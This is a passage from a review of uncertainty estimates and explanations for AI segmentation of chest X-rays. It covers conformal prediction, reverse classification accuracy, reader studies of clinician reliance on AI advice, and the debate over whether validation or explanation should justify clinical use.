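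The guarantee holds only on average over patients, and only if new patients resemble those used for calibration. If 100 of 1,000 patients have AP images and the method fails for all of them, it can still meet its 90% target. The guarantee can also hold for a mask that is much too large. The mask that follows the fat pad covers the whole heart, so it passes a test for missed pixels. To limit wrongly included pixels, *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shrinks the mask to an inner region instead of widening it. If the original mask is empty, widening it will not reveal a pneumothorax.

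A stricter target also increases the share of the image marked as ambiguous. In a test on synthetic images, *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) found that this share rose from 3.1% at a target of 90% to 16.8% at 95%.

Hospitals should ask what a vendor's guarantee covers. The system in *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) displays masks of tubes, but its conformal guarantee applies to labels such as "abnormal position", not to the pixels in those masks.

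### Reverse classification accuracy

Reverse classification accuracy (RCA) estimates the Dice score of a new mask by asking whether the mask would be a good example to learn from. Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, set out four steps:

1. The tool segments the new X-ray.
2. Software treats the mask as if it were true and builds a second segmentation model from this one image.
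3. The second model segments a set of reference images that have known outlines.
4. Software computes the Dice for each reference image and takes the best as its estimate for the new mask.

If the scores on the four reference images are 0.62, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93, the estimate is the highest, 0.93. Valindria and colleagues use the highest score because a model built from one image will work only on similar images. A good mask should therefore lead to a good result on at least one reference image, while a bad mask should not lead to a good result on any of them.

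Gaggion and colleagues used RCA to give every set of masks in *CheXmask* a quality score. Their second model stretches the new X-ray until it lines up with a reference X-ray, applies the same stretch to the mask and compares the result with the reference outline. It does this for the five most similar reference X-rays. Gaggion and colleagues averaged the five scores instead of taking the best one, because the average correlated slightly better with the true Dice (0.94 against 0.93).

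They recommend using only masks with a score above 0.7. They chose this cut-off after looking at low-scoring images, which included side views labelled as frontal, very noisy X-rays and an X-ray of a mobile phone. A score of 0.7 does not mean a true Dice of 0.7, because the estimates run low. The estimates average 0.83 to 0.85 across the five collections, whereas the lung and heart masks that physicians checked had average Dice scores above 0.9.

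When Chapagai and colleagues applied the cut-off to their NIH test images, 98.8% passed. The cut-off is good at removing images that don't belong in the collection, but a mask that passes can still be wrong in a way that matters. For example, RCA is unlikely to flag a heart mask that is 6% too wide, because the mask's Dice is still 0.97.

One advantage of RCA over disagreement between models is that it compares the mask with outlines that people drew. If five models all wrongly include a large area beside the heart, their masks should score lower when warped onto the reference X-rays. The method is less promising for pneumothorax, because air can collect in different places. A correct mask at the top of one patient's lung may match nothing in the reference X-rays and get a low score.

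### Tests on chest X-rays and at other hospitals

*ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these signals on JSRT, a public collection of chest X-rays. It replaced the warping step with general segmentation models that can copy a task from one example, which cut the time per image from about a minute to less than a second. The table shows how strongly each signal correlated with the mask's true quality, ignoring minus signs. Border distance is the 95th-percentile distance between the two outlines.

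| Signal | Lung Dice | Heart Dice | Heart border distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA with UniverSeg | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| RCA with SAM 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The last column shows that test-time augmentation closely tracked the heart's Dice score but was of little use for predicting how far the heart's border was out of place, which is a problem for anyone measuring the heart.

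All these correlations are probably stronger than they would be in a hospital. The researchers got masks of varied quality by stopping training early and saving the results of half-trained models. Gaggion and colleagues did the same when they validated RCA. Telling a very bad mask from a good one is easier than finding the few faulty masks that a finished product makes, and a half-trained model may make different errors from a good model at a new hospital.

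*ConfIC-RCA* also turns the estimate into an interval that should contain the true Dice 90% of the time. On JSRT, the intervals contained it in 87% to 93% of cases, depending on the method, but on other kinds of image the figure fell as low as 82%. The paper attributes the shortfall to differences between the calibration and test images, and warns that a change of scanner or patient population could have the same effect. In another test, on liver CT, intervals calibrated on 200 images contained the true Dice only 54% of the time, compared with around 90% in the main results for the same collection.

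*CheXmask-U* comes closest to testing an uncertainty signal on chest X-rays from several hospitals. In all five collections, masks with higher uncertainty had lower RCA scores. Average uncertainty also separated unsuitable images, defined as those with an RCA score below 0.7, from suitable ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 for one version of the model and 0.93 for another. This shows that two automatic scores agree, but radiologists might have sorted the images differently. Worryingly, the uncertainty of the version that scored 0.98 rose as the researchers added noise to the X-rays, then fell again when the noise became severe.

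It is hard to find a direct test of chest X-ray uncertainty maps that uses radiologists' outlines from a hospital that supplied no training data. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) ran a similar test on blood vessels in photographs of the retina. On two unfamiliar image collections, the model's Dice score fell by 6 to 7 points, but uncertainty still separated wrong pixels from right ones with AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.835, close to the original value. The paper concludes that the signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data, but the figures show only that it remained about as reliable. This is encouraging for chest X-rays, although detecting wrong pixels along a thin vessel is a different task from detecting that a whole pneumothorax is missing from the mask.

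### What clinicians want to see

The best evidence on uncertainty displays comes from radiotherapy. In *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024) showed ten displays to 16 clinicians at four institutions. Most had used automatic outlines for years but didn't know that software could estimate uncertainty. After hearing an explanation, all agreed that these estimates would help.

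The radiotherapy clinicians preferred an outline in two colours, green where the model was confident and red where it wasn't. They rated it 3.87 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for a percentage for the whole structure. Many said they had a "binary mind", and that without an agreed threshold two colleagues would read the same percentage differently. The radiographers in the study by Champendal and colleagues did want a number, but they were judging whether an image was usable, while the radiotherapy clinicians had to decide which parts of an outline to correct.

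Several groups suggested first showing a single flag for the whole structure, then showing the coloured outline only if the flag was red. That would suit a chest X-ray, where the reader has little time and usually doesn't need the detail. Red and green would be a poor choice because some readers are colour blind. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, a study of heat maps for classifiers, some participants reported difficulty with the colours for this reason, and others asked for a confidence level beside the picture.

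With a two-colour display, the developer has to make the difficult decision of where to set the threshold between green and the other colour. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) sets the threshold by workload, highlighting only the most uncertain 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the volume. With one of its two methods, the 1% setting spread the highlighting across the mask and barely marked the areas the model had missed. On a chest X-ray, 1% of the pixels is slightly more than the area of the median pneumothorax in SIIM-ACR, so the highlighting could all fall on the blurred border of the heart and leave a missed pocket of air unmarked.

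Green areas can also mislead clinicians. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, oncologists were less likely to edit regions that the map showed as certain. This saves time when the model is right, but if the model traces the fat pad by mistake with high certainty, the map makes clinicians less likely to correct the error.

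## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

Explanations can change what clinicians do. For example, oncologists edit an outline less often where an uncertainty map marks it as certain. Whether clinicians' decisions improve depends on how often the AI is right and whether the explanation helps them notice when it is wrong. Researchers have to test this with a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose cases with and without the explanation. Most published reader studies concern classifiers, and several used a simulated AI whose answers and explanations the researchers had prepared.

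### What a reader study has to compare

A sound reader study of explanations has clinicians read the same cases with no AI, with the AI's output alone, and with the output plus the explanation. The difference in results between the last two conditions is the effect of the explanation.

Some studies don't test how clinicians perform when they see the AI's finding without an explanation. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care doctors looked for a pneumothorax unaided, then reviewed the same X-ray with the software's heat maps and gave a final diagnosis. This design can show whether the software helps, but not whether the heat maps help more than the label "pneumothorax" alone. Part of any improvement could also come from looking at the image twice.

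*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, on diabetic eye disease, includes all three conditions. Six ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs unaided, then with the model's answer and confidence, and finally with up to 12 boxes around the areas that contributed most to the answer. Three of the six ophthalmologists were also authors, which weakens the study.

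Having each clinician read the same cases in every condition keeps differences in skill between clinicians from skewing the comparison, but readers may remember a case. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* left at least four weeks between two sessions. The researchers also split the brain scans into two sets and gave the nine readers AI annotations for only one set per session, so practice couldn't consistently favour one condition.

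In a study, some of the AI's answers have to be wrong, and the clinicians must not know which. If the AI is always right, a clinician who checks every answer can look the same as one who accepts them all. The aneurysm study included ten false alarms for this reason.

The study should then measure accuracy, appropriate reliance and time. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Agreement alone doesn't measure this. If a radiologist agrees with the AI on 80 of 100 cases but gave the same answer unaided on 70 of them, the AI changed at most 10 of those 80 answers. Researchers also need to report time separately for right and wrong AI answers, because an explanation that slows readers only when the AI is wrong may be working as intended.

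### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose clinicians answer a yes-or-no question about 100 X-rays, and the AI is right on 80. Without an explanation, they follow 60 of the AI's 80 right answers and 8 of its 20 wrong ones. They overrule the other 12 wrong answers, so they get 60 + 12 = 72 cases right. With an explanation, they follow 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. They overrule the other 6 wrong answers, so they get 72 + 6 = 78 cases right.

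Average accuracy has risen by six points, but errors from following wrong advice have also risen, from 8 to 14. A clinician who accepted every AI answer without looking at the X-ray would get 80 cases right, so the gain could come entirely from clinicians checking less.

The benefit also depends on the AI's accuracy:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is the share of its right answers that clinicians follow, and b is the share of its wrong answers that they overrule. The explanation raised a from 0.75 to 0.90 and lowered b from 0.60 to 0.30.

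| Share of cases in which the AI is right | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 78% |
| 67% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 69% | 66% |

The same explanation makes clinicians more accurate only where the AI is right in more than two-thirds of cases, so at a hospital where the AI is right in 60%, it makes them less accurate. If a study reports a and b separately, a hospital can put in its own value of p, although the rates may shift once clinicians have seen the AI make mistakes. The formula also gives a missed pneumothorax the same weight as a false alarm, which few clinicians would do.

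### Chest X-ray experiments with imitation AI

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, measured only the first of these two rates. In an online experiment, 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. For half of each doctor's cases, the advice was meant to come with arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. Some doctors were told that the advice came from an AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, a radiologist on the research team had prepared all the advice and arrows, and every diagnosis was correct.

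Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency medicine doctors by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The analysis covered only six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

Because the advice was always correct, the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the doctor agreed with the advice. A doctor who accepted all of it without opening an image would have scored 100%. The result therefore shows that arrows made non-radiologists more willing to accept correct advice, but not whether arrows would have helped them reject wrong advice.

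Gaube and colleagues gave participants only correct advice, to test an ideal case. They expect that these participants would also have followed wrong advice, as physicians often did in the team's earlier study, which used the same X-rays. The earlier group, which saw some wrong advice, rated the quality of correct AI advice without arrows at 4.96 out of 7, compared with 5.28 for the new group. This is some evidence that clinicians' willingness to follow an AI depends on the errors they have seen it make.

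Prinster and colleagues (2024) included some wrong AI advice in their study. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI. The explanation was either a box around the abnormal area or a set of similar images from earlier cases.

| AI advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with similar cases |
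|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

If the AI were right in 80% of cases, these rates would give an overall accuracy of 79.0% with boxes and 73.5% with similar cases. Physicians also took less time to consider the advice when it came with boxes. But when the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong too, whichever explanation the physicians saw. Both groups saw an explanation, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have done with the advice alone.

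A box, like a mask, marks a location. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that they believed came from an AI, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The table shows each radiologist's accuracy without and with boxes, as reported in the paper's 2025 preprint.

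| Imitation AI output | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on a real abnormality | 69.8% → 83.3% | 82.3% → 99.0% | 63.5% → 85.4% |
| Box on a normal X-ray | 100% → 91.7% | 58.3% → 16.7% | 100% → 83.3% |
| No box on an abnormal X-ray | 58.3% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 16.7% | 41.7% → 58.3% |
| No box on a normal X-ray | 93.8% → 72.9% | 64.6% → 97.9% | 95.8% → 87.5% |

All three radiologists found more abnormalities when a box marked them. Radiologist 2 almost always followed the boxes, and was very accurate when the boxes were right but very inaccurate when they were wrong. The other two were somewhat less accurate on the AI's false alarms but found slightly more of the abnormalities it had missed. Each group of cases with wrong AI output was small, so a single case changes a percentage by about eight points. Every radiologist also read with the boxes first, so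 practice may have improved the later readings without them.

Wrong AI output also made radiologists less accurate in a study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the radiologists' false negatives rose from 2.7% without AI to 20.7–33.0%, depending on how the study presented the AI results. When it wrongly reported an abnormality, false positives rose from 51.4% to 80.5–86.0%. The high rate of false positives without AI suggests that the cases or the reading conditions were not typical of routine work.

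### Experiments with real heat maps

Wollek, Graf and colleagues used a real classifier in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*. One experienced radiologist and two residents looked for pneumothorax on 160 X-rays. They answered first with the classifier's prediction beside the image, and again after a heat map appeared. Grad-CAM produced 70 of the maps, and a method that uses the attention weights of a vision transformer produced another 70. The researchers made 10 more from the true outlines and 10 from random patterns. The random maps are a useful control because readers may praise any coloured overlay.

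The heat maps barely changed the readers' answers. Sensitivity rose from 64% (211 of 330 readings) to 65% (216 of 330), and specificity stayed at 84%. Grad-CAM brought no improvement, and the attention-based maps added three correct readings out of 135. A change this small could easily be due to chance, though the paper describes it as improved sensitivity and recommends more research.

In the published counts, readers found 77% of the pneumothoraces the classifier had recognised before seeing the heat map and 79% afterwards. For those the classifier had missed, the figures were 41% and 43%, so the heat maps did little to help readers find them. Readers probably did worse on these cases partly because they and the classifier struggled with the same faint pneumothoraces. But the study didn't include a reading without AI, so it can't separate the difficulty of the cases from reliance on the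 AI.

Wagner and Schlippe tested a wider range of explanations in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Their 33 participants, 15% of whom were medical students, saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each of eight explanation types. These combined heat maps, boxes, written reports and chatbot conversations. The researchers made at least some of the displays from public images and published methods, so the explanations were partly simulated.

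Across all explanation types, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false answers. With a box and a report, the combination that participants rated best, 32% of the answers were still false and 20% were partly false. But each type came with only one wrong diagnosis, so a difference between two types may only mean that one X-ray was harder. Half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept, and participants who noticed this may have become more suspicious than they would be at work.

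### Evidence from other kinds of image

The same pattern appears beyond chest X-rays. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About two-thirds (33 of 51) involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the review rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

In one of the stronger studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans under all three conditions. They were right in 82.5% of readings without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Most of the benefit came from the prediction. The heat map added 0.8 points, or about 7 of 875 readings, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the explanation led a neurosurgeon to change an answer, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

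More explanation can also make decisions worse. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, accuracy fell as researchers added a map of the tumour's location, and then more detail, to a simple confidence score. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not offset the effect of a biased model on clinicians' diagnoses.

Results from real clinical work are mixed. In one emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after receiving predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps for COVID-19 pneumonia while treating patients. By contrast, a study of narrowed neck arteries reported a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres. Ud Din and colleagues attribute such differences to the clinical setting, the specialty and the design of the explanation, but there are too few studies to say which matters most.

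### Evidence on masks

Trials that show clinicians a mask with and without an explanation are hard to find. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) comes close, because the AI being explained was a real pneumothorax segmentation network, which reports a pneumothorax if enough pixels have a high probability. The researchers showed these pixel probabilities as a "saliency map", so participants saw the mask before thresholding rather than a reason for it.

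The study also tested Bayesian Teaching, a method that chooses past cases to help a person predict the AI's answer. For each new X-ray, the software sampled 10,000 sets of four training images. Each set contained one image where the AI had correctly detected a pneumothorax, one where it had missed one, one false alarm and one correct negative. The software fitted a simple decision rule to each set and picked a set whose rule gave the same answer as the AI for the new X-ray.

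Seven radiology residents and one medical student correctly predicted the AI's answer in an average of six of eight cases, compared with about four expected from guessing. They then decided whether to certify the AI for similar images, sometimes with the pixel map alone and sometimes with the four examples too. They certified it in 46 of the 64 trials when it was right and 25 of the 64 when it was wrong. Adding the examples made no reliable difference.

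Folke and colleagues describe this as appropriate trust, and the difference is in the direction that appropriate trust would produce. But every participant saw a pixel map, so the study can't show that the map caused the difference. Participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with it, and they gave agreement as a reason for 16 of the 25 wrong certifications, so they may have been relying on their own reading of the X-ray rather than on the map.

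The participants' comments are more encouraging. Some noticed that the AI had judged one part of the lung correctly but made a mistake elsewhere, which they could not have seen from the label "pneumothorax" alone.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a mask to help clinicians more than a heat map. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when they were simpler than the task. Checking an outline is simpler than searching the whole X-ray for air, whereas nobody can check a heat map's faithfulness by eye. An empty mask saves no time, because the clinician still has to read the whole X-ray to confirm that there is no pneumothorax.

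A trial of a pneumothorax tool could show radiologists the X-ray alone, the X-ray with a mask, and the X-ray with a mask and an uncertainty map. Some masks should be wrong, including one that follows a skin fold, an empty one that misses a thin rim of air, and one that covers only part of the air. The researchers would score both the diagnosis and the radiologist's final edited outline.

Studies of explanations would have to count the good masks that radiologists spoil as well as the wrong ones they correct. Suppose that with the mask alone, radiologists correct 12 of 20 wrong masks and spoil 2 of 80 good ones, which leaves 10 wrong masks. With an uncertainty map, they correct 15 but spoil 6, which leaves 11. The map helps them correct more errors but makes the final set of masks slightly worse.

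### Stated trust and actual decisions

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation do not reliably predict how it affects their decisions. Among the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 24 of the 33 that measured trust reported an increase, and 20 of the 22 that measured perceived usefulness reported positive results. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and only two of those found a benefit.

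Participants in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* preferred Grad-CAM to LIME for coherence and trust, although they had doubts about its use in the clinic. Their ratings can help a developer choose a display that clinicians find acceptable, but don't show whether either method would improve diagnoses.

Clinicians can also say they trust an AI and still reject many of its answers. In *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System*, Rong, Castner and colleagues (2022) asked five clinicians to judge six chest X-rays each. A real model scored 13 findings and used those scores, which the clinicians could adjust, to propose pneumonia, heart failure or a normal result. The clinicians gave the model a trust score of 3.2 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint, but agreed with only 46.4% of its diagnoses.

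In the researchers' own tests, the model was right 74% of the time. If it did equally well on the X-rays in the study, the clinicians rejected a correct answer in at least 28% of cases, which means they relied on the model too little. Rong and colleagues also conclude that the clinicians mostly accepted the model's explanations, because the two sets of scores did not differ significantly. With so few readings, that is weak evidence of agreement.

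People's opinions of an explanation sometimes match its effect on their decisions. Wagner and Schlippe's participants rated heat maps less understandable than no explanation (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5), and heat maps also led to the most false diagnoses. Participants rated heat maps lowest for speed too, but the study did not measure speed.

### Novices and experts

Correct advice can help less experienced readers more than experienced ones, but wrong advice can also harm them more. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, internal and emergency medicine doctors with annotated AI advice reached an accuracy of 86.8%, close to the 88.0% that radiologists reached with unannotated advice from a supposed colleague. This is promising for hospitals with no radiologist on duty at night, provided the advice is correct.

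*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from an imitation AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
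|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still made mistakes in over half of the cases. The AI's wrong suggestions may have been for harder mammograms, which would exaggerate the drop in accuracy in all three experience groups.

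Experience doesn't fully explain how clinicians respond to AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers, although the qualified ones scored higher in every condition. Participants viewed the images on their own devices, and accuracy was lower than expected, which may have hidden a real difference. In the eye-tracking study, the three radiologists agreed with the imitation AI in 71%, 77% and 95% of cases. A hospital that trains only its junior staff could miss an experienced colleague who follows the AI nearly every time.

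### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. This gives them something to compare it with, and lets the hospital count how often they change their minds and whether the change was right. Answering first doesn't prevent all bad changes, since the neurosurgeons did so and nearly a third of the changes they made after an explanation were wrong. To find out whether it reduces them, researchers would have to assign some readers to see the AI first and others to see it second, and show both groups the same wrong AI answers. Answering first also takes more time, and it doesn't suit software that moves urgent X-rays up the queue, because clinicians know the AI has flagged an image before they open it.

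Training might also reduce over-reliance, depending on what it covers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, readers first watched a ten-minute video and went through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision, the correct answer and the location of any cancer. All the readers had this training, so the study can't show what difference it made. The aneurysm study began with five cases in which the AI was right, to build trust. Such training could make over-reliance worse. The radiographers in the study by Champendal and colleagues changed their minds about explanations after seeing the software fail, which is a good reason to include failures in training.

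Heat maps may be more useful in training than in daily reading. Readers in the study by Wollek and colleagues said afterwards that the maps had helped them understand the classifier's strengths and weaknesses, including its attention to chest tubes. A radiologist who has learned about this attention to tubes from 20 examples may check every X-ray with a tube more carefully, without needing a heat map each time. A developer could test this by training half of the readers with such examples and comparing how many tube-related false alarms each group accepts.

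A third option is to show the explanation only on request. This keeps the screen clear and matches what radiologists say they would do when they disagree with an AI. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography experiment, radiologists frequently consulted the heat map, often before looking at the AI's suggestion, but seldom used the numerical explanations. When the suggestion was wrong, 72% of their diagnoses were wrong too, and neither the explanations nor an attempt to influence their attitudes to AI beforehand made a significant difference to their errors. The researchers had made the explanations by hand, so poor heat map software can't explain this result.

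If explanations appear only on request, a radiologist who does not suspect that a mask is wrong will also not ask to see its explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A warning based on the tool's uncertainty could prompt a closer look, but only if that uncertainty is high for the masks it gets wrong.

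The more promising remedies make clinicians weigh alternatives. Ud Din and colleagues describe two small studies of this kind. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Specialists benefited most. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and how well their trust matched the AI's performance.

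According to the review, example-based explanations reduce over-reliance most consistently, but the evidence is limited. The review's most rigorous study of such explanations had 118 participants, none of them medical experts. In the much larger chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, showing physicians similar cases protected them from wrong advice hardly any better than showing them boxes. Showing past cases may therefore not be enough unless the display also makes clinicians consider that the AI could be wrong.

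For a pneumothorax mask, such a display could show the evidence for and against a pneumothorax next to the outline. A visible lung edge with no lung markings beyond it supports a pneumothorax, while markings that continue past the line suggest a skin fold. A radiologist can check both signs on the X-ray within seconds. A reader study that deliberately includes X-rays with skin folds would test whether the display reduces false alarms.

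## Validated performance, explanation and what regulators require

Explanations have done little so far to improve clinicians' decisions, and researchers disagree about whether hospitals need them or whether good test results for the AI are enough. Regulators mostly ask for test results.

### The case for relying on validation

Holm (2026), in the *European Journal of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging*, names two positions on AI tools whose workings are opaque. Supporters of the Validation View think thorough testing is enough to justify using such a tool. Supporters of the Explanation View think clinicians should use one only if it also explains its results.

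For the first position, Holm cites a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam about the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care. They called for "thorough and rigorous validation" to the standards that already apply to drugs and devices. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it helps patients, although nobody fully understands how it works. A segmentation tool with equally good evidence would deserve the same acceptance.

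Ghassemi and colleagues also warned that explanations can falsely reassure clinicians. Suppose a heat map is bright over the top of the left lung, where a radiologist sees a small pneumothorax. The model may have used the edge of the lung or a wire that crosses the same area. The map looks the same in both cases, and a radiologist who has already seen the pneumothorax is likely to assume the model used the edge of the lung.

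In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and many colleagues (2026), including Ghassemi, make a more abstract argument. They treat an explanation as a second, simpler model of the AI model. If the second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be opaque and wouldn't need explaining. If it doesn't match, the explanation is unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown. They would rather have qualified experts check an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

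This argument proves less than it seems to, because an incomplete explanation can still be right about one thing. If painting a chest drain out of an X-ray makes the mask disappear, the model depends on the drain, even though the rest of its computation remains unexplained. Afroogh and colleagues criticize explanations meant to win users' trust, but accept that the same methods can help developers debug a model. They also cite Hoffman's study of 34 explainable systems, which found that interactive explanations helped users most but few systems offered them.

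The comparison with drugs has a weakness too. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model can become much less accurate when the scanners or patients change. When Chapagai and colleagues moved a classifier from one American hospital to another, it lost almost all its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs. Validation therefore has to be repeated, or at least checked, at each site, as the radiologists who wanted external validation seem to recognise.

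The evidence is often weaker than the Validation View assumes. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that prospective trials of AI devices "remain relatively lacking" and that most imaging models have been trained only on past data. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA reviewed several years of clearances for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put every application on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these makers had already marketed a similar product.

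Even an excellent trial shows only how often a model's masks are right. If 950 of 1,000 masks in the trial were right, a radiologist still doesn't know whether the one on the screen is wrong. This supports only explanations that can separate right masks from wrong ones, although defenders of explanations sometimes use it to argue for explanations in general. Heat maps have been poor at flagging classifiers' errors, and uncertainty scores are more promising.

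### The case for requiring explanations

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021) draws on five large European projects to set out six principles for AI in medical imaging: explainability, fairness, universality, traceability, usability and robustness. It includes a 55-point checklist for developers, evaluators, users and regulators. The principles are recommendations from researchers and have no legal force.

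One of their arguments for explanations concerns fairness. Testing can show that a tool works less well for one group of patients, but an explanation may help show why, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a tool might draw worse lung masks for women than for men. If it learned from too few images of women, the developer needs more of them. If breast tissue blurs the lower edge of the lung and the tool follows the wrong line, more images with the same poor labels won't help.

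Testing can reveal differences in accuracy between patient groups without a heat map. In *FUTURE-AI*, Lekadir and colleagues describe a heart segmentation model trained on a dataset with nearly equal numbers of men and women, 80% of them White. Its accuracy was similar for both sexes, but it was 93% for White patients and 83% for Chinese patients. The researchers needed only the results for each group to find this gap, and the make-up of the training data suggested a cause.

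Lekadir and colleagues also raise the possibility of a shortcut that no clinician could notice. Early research suggests that AI can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray when medical experts can't, so a model could treat patients differently because of their race. They connect this worry to explainability, but a heat map probably wouldn't resolve it. The signs of race may be spread over the whole image, like the compression traces in the COVID-19 datasets, and a bright patch over the lungs would look normal. Testing each group separately would be more likely to expose the harm, although it wouldn't show how the model recognised the group.

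Explanations therefore seem most useful after testing has found a problem. This claim is weaker than the Explanation View's, because it gives developers a reason to use explanations without requiring one for every X-ray.

### Whether clinicians can check the result

Holm takes a position between the two views, based on whether clinicians could do the task themselves. The paper comes from a project on cachexia, a severe wasting of muscle and fat, in patients with lung cancer. The project uses three AI tools:

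- MOOSE outlines healthy organs on CT scans.
- LION outlines tumours on PET scans, which is harder because tumours vary in shape, size and place, and some healthy tissue also takes up the tracer.
- A classifier, still in development, sorts patients by stage of cachexia from measurements of many organs.

After a series of meetings, the project's doctors, data scientists, sociologists and philosophers concluded that MOOSE and LION need proven accuracy, not explanations, because a qualified person can look at the scan and see whether the outline is right. Nobody can check the cachexia classifier this way, because its predictions rest on patterns learned from several hundred patients. For that tool, the team chose SHAP, which estimates how much each measurement contributed to the prediction.

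The conclusion comes from discussions within one project, not from an experiment, and the team had itself developed MOOSE. Besides accuracy, LION's users wanted the software to mark difficult areas where its confidence was low, such as inflamed tissue that it might mislabel as a tumour. Holm accepts that explanations can add value when a segmentation model is wrong or uncertain, because they may help identify recurring errors.

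On a chest X-ray, the lung and heart masks are like MOOSE's outlines, and a pneumothorax mask is more like LION's. But whether good test results are enough also depends on who is reading the mask. A chest radiologist can check a thin outline at the top of the lung and would need only good test results, while an emergency physician at night may not be able to check it and would then need something more.

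The FDA has expressed doubt about how well even specialists can check AI output. In 2026, it rejected a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, to exempt four types of radiology software from premarket review under certain conditions. The company argued that radiologists readily detect changes in the software that affect safety, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. According to Carey, the FDA replied that the true state of a patient's disease may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. For instance, a doctor can't be certain whether an alarm on a screening mammogram is true or false without a biopsy.

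Chest X-rays present a similar problem. A radiologist who sees a faint line near the top of the lung may need a second X-ray or a CT scan to tell the edge of the lung from a skin fold. Someone who can draw an outline may still miss an error in the software's outline, and in the reader studies, wrong AI output misled radiologists too.

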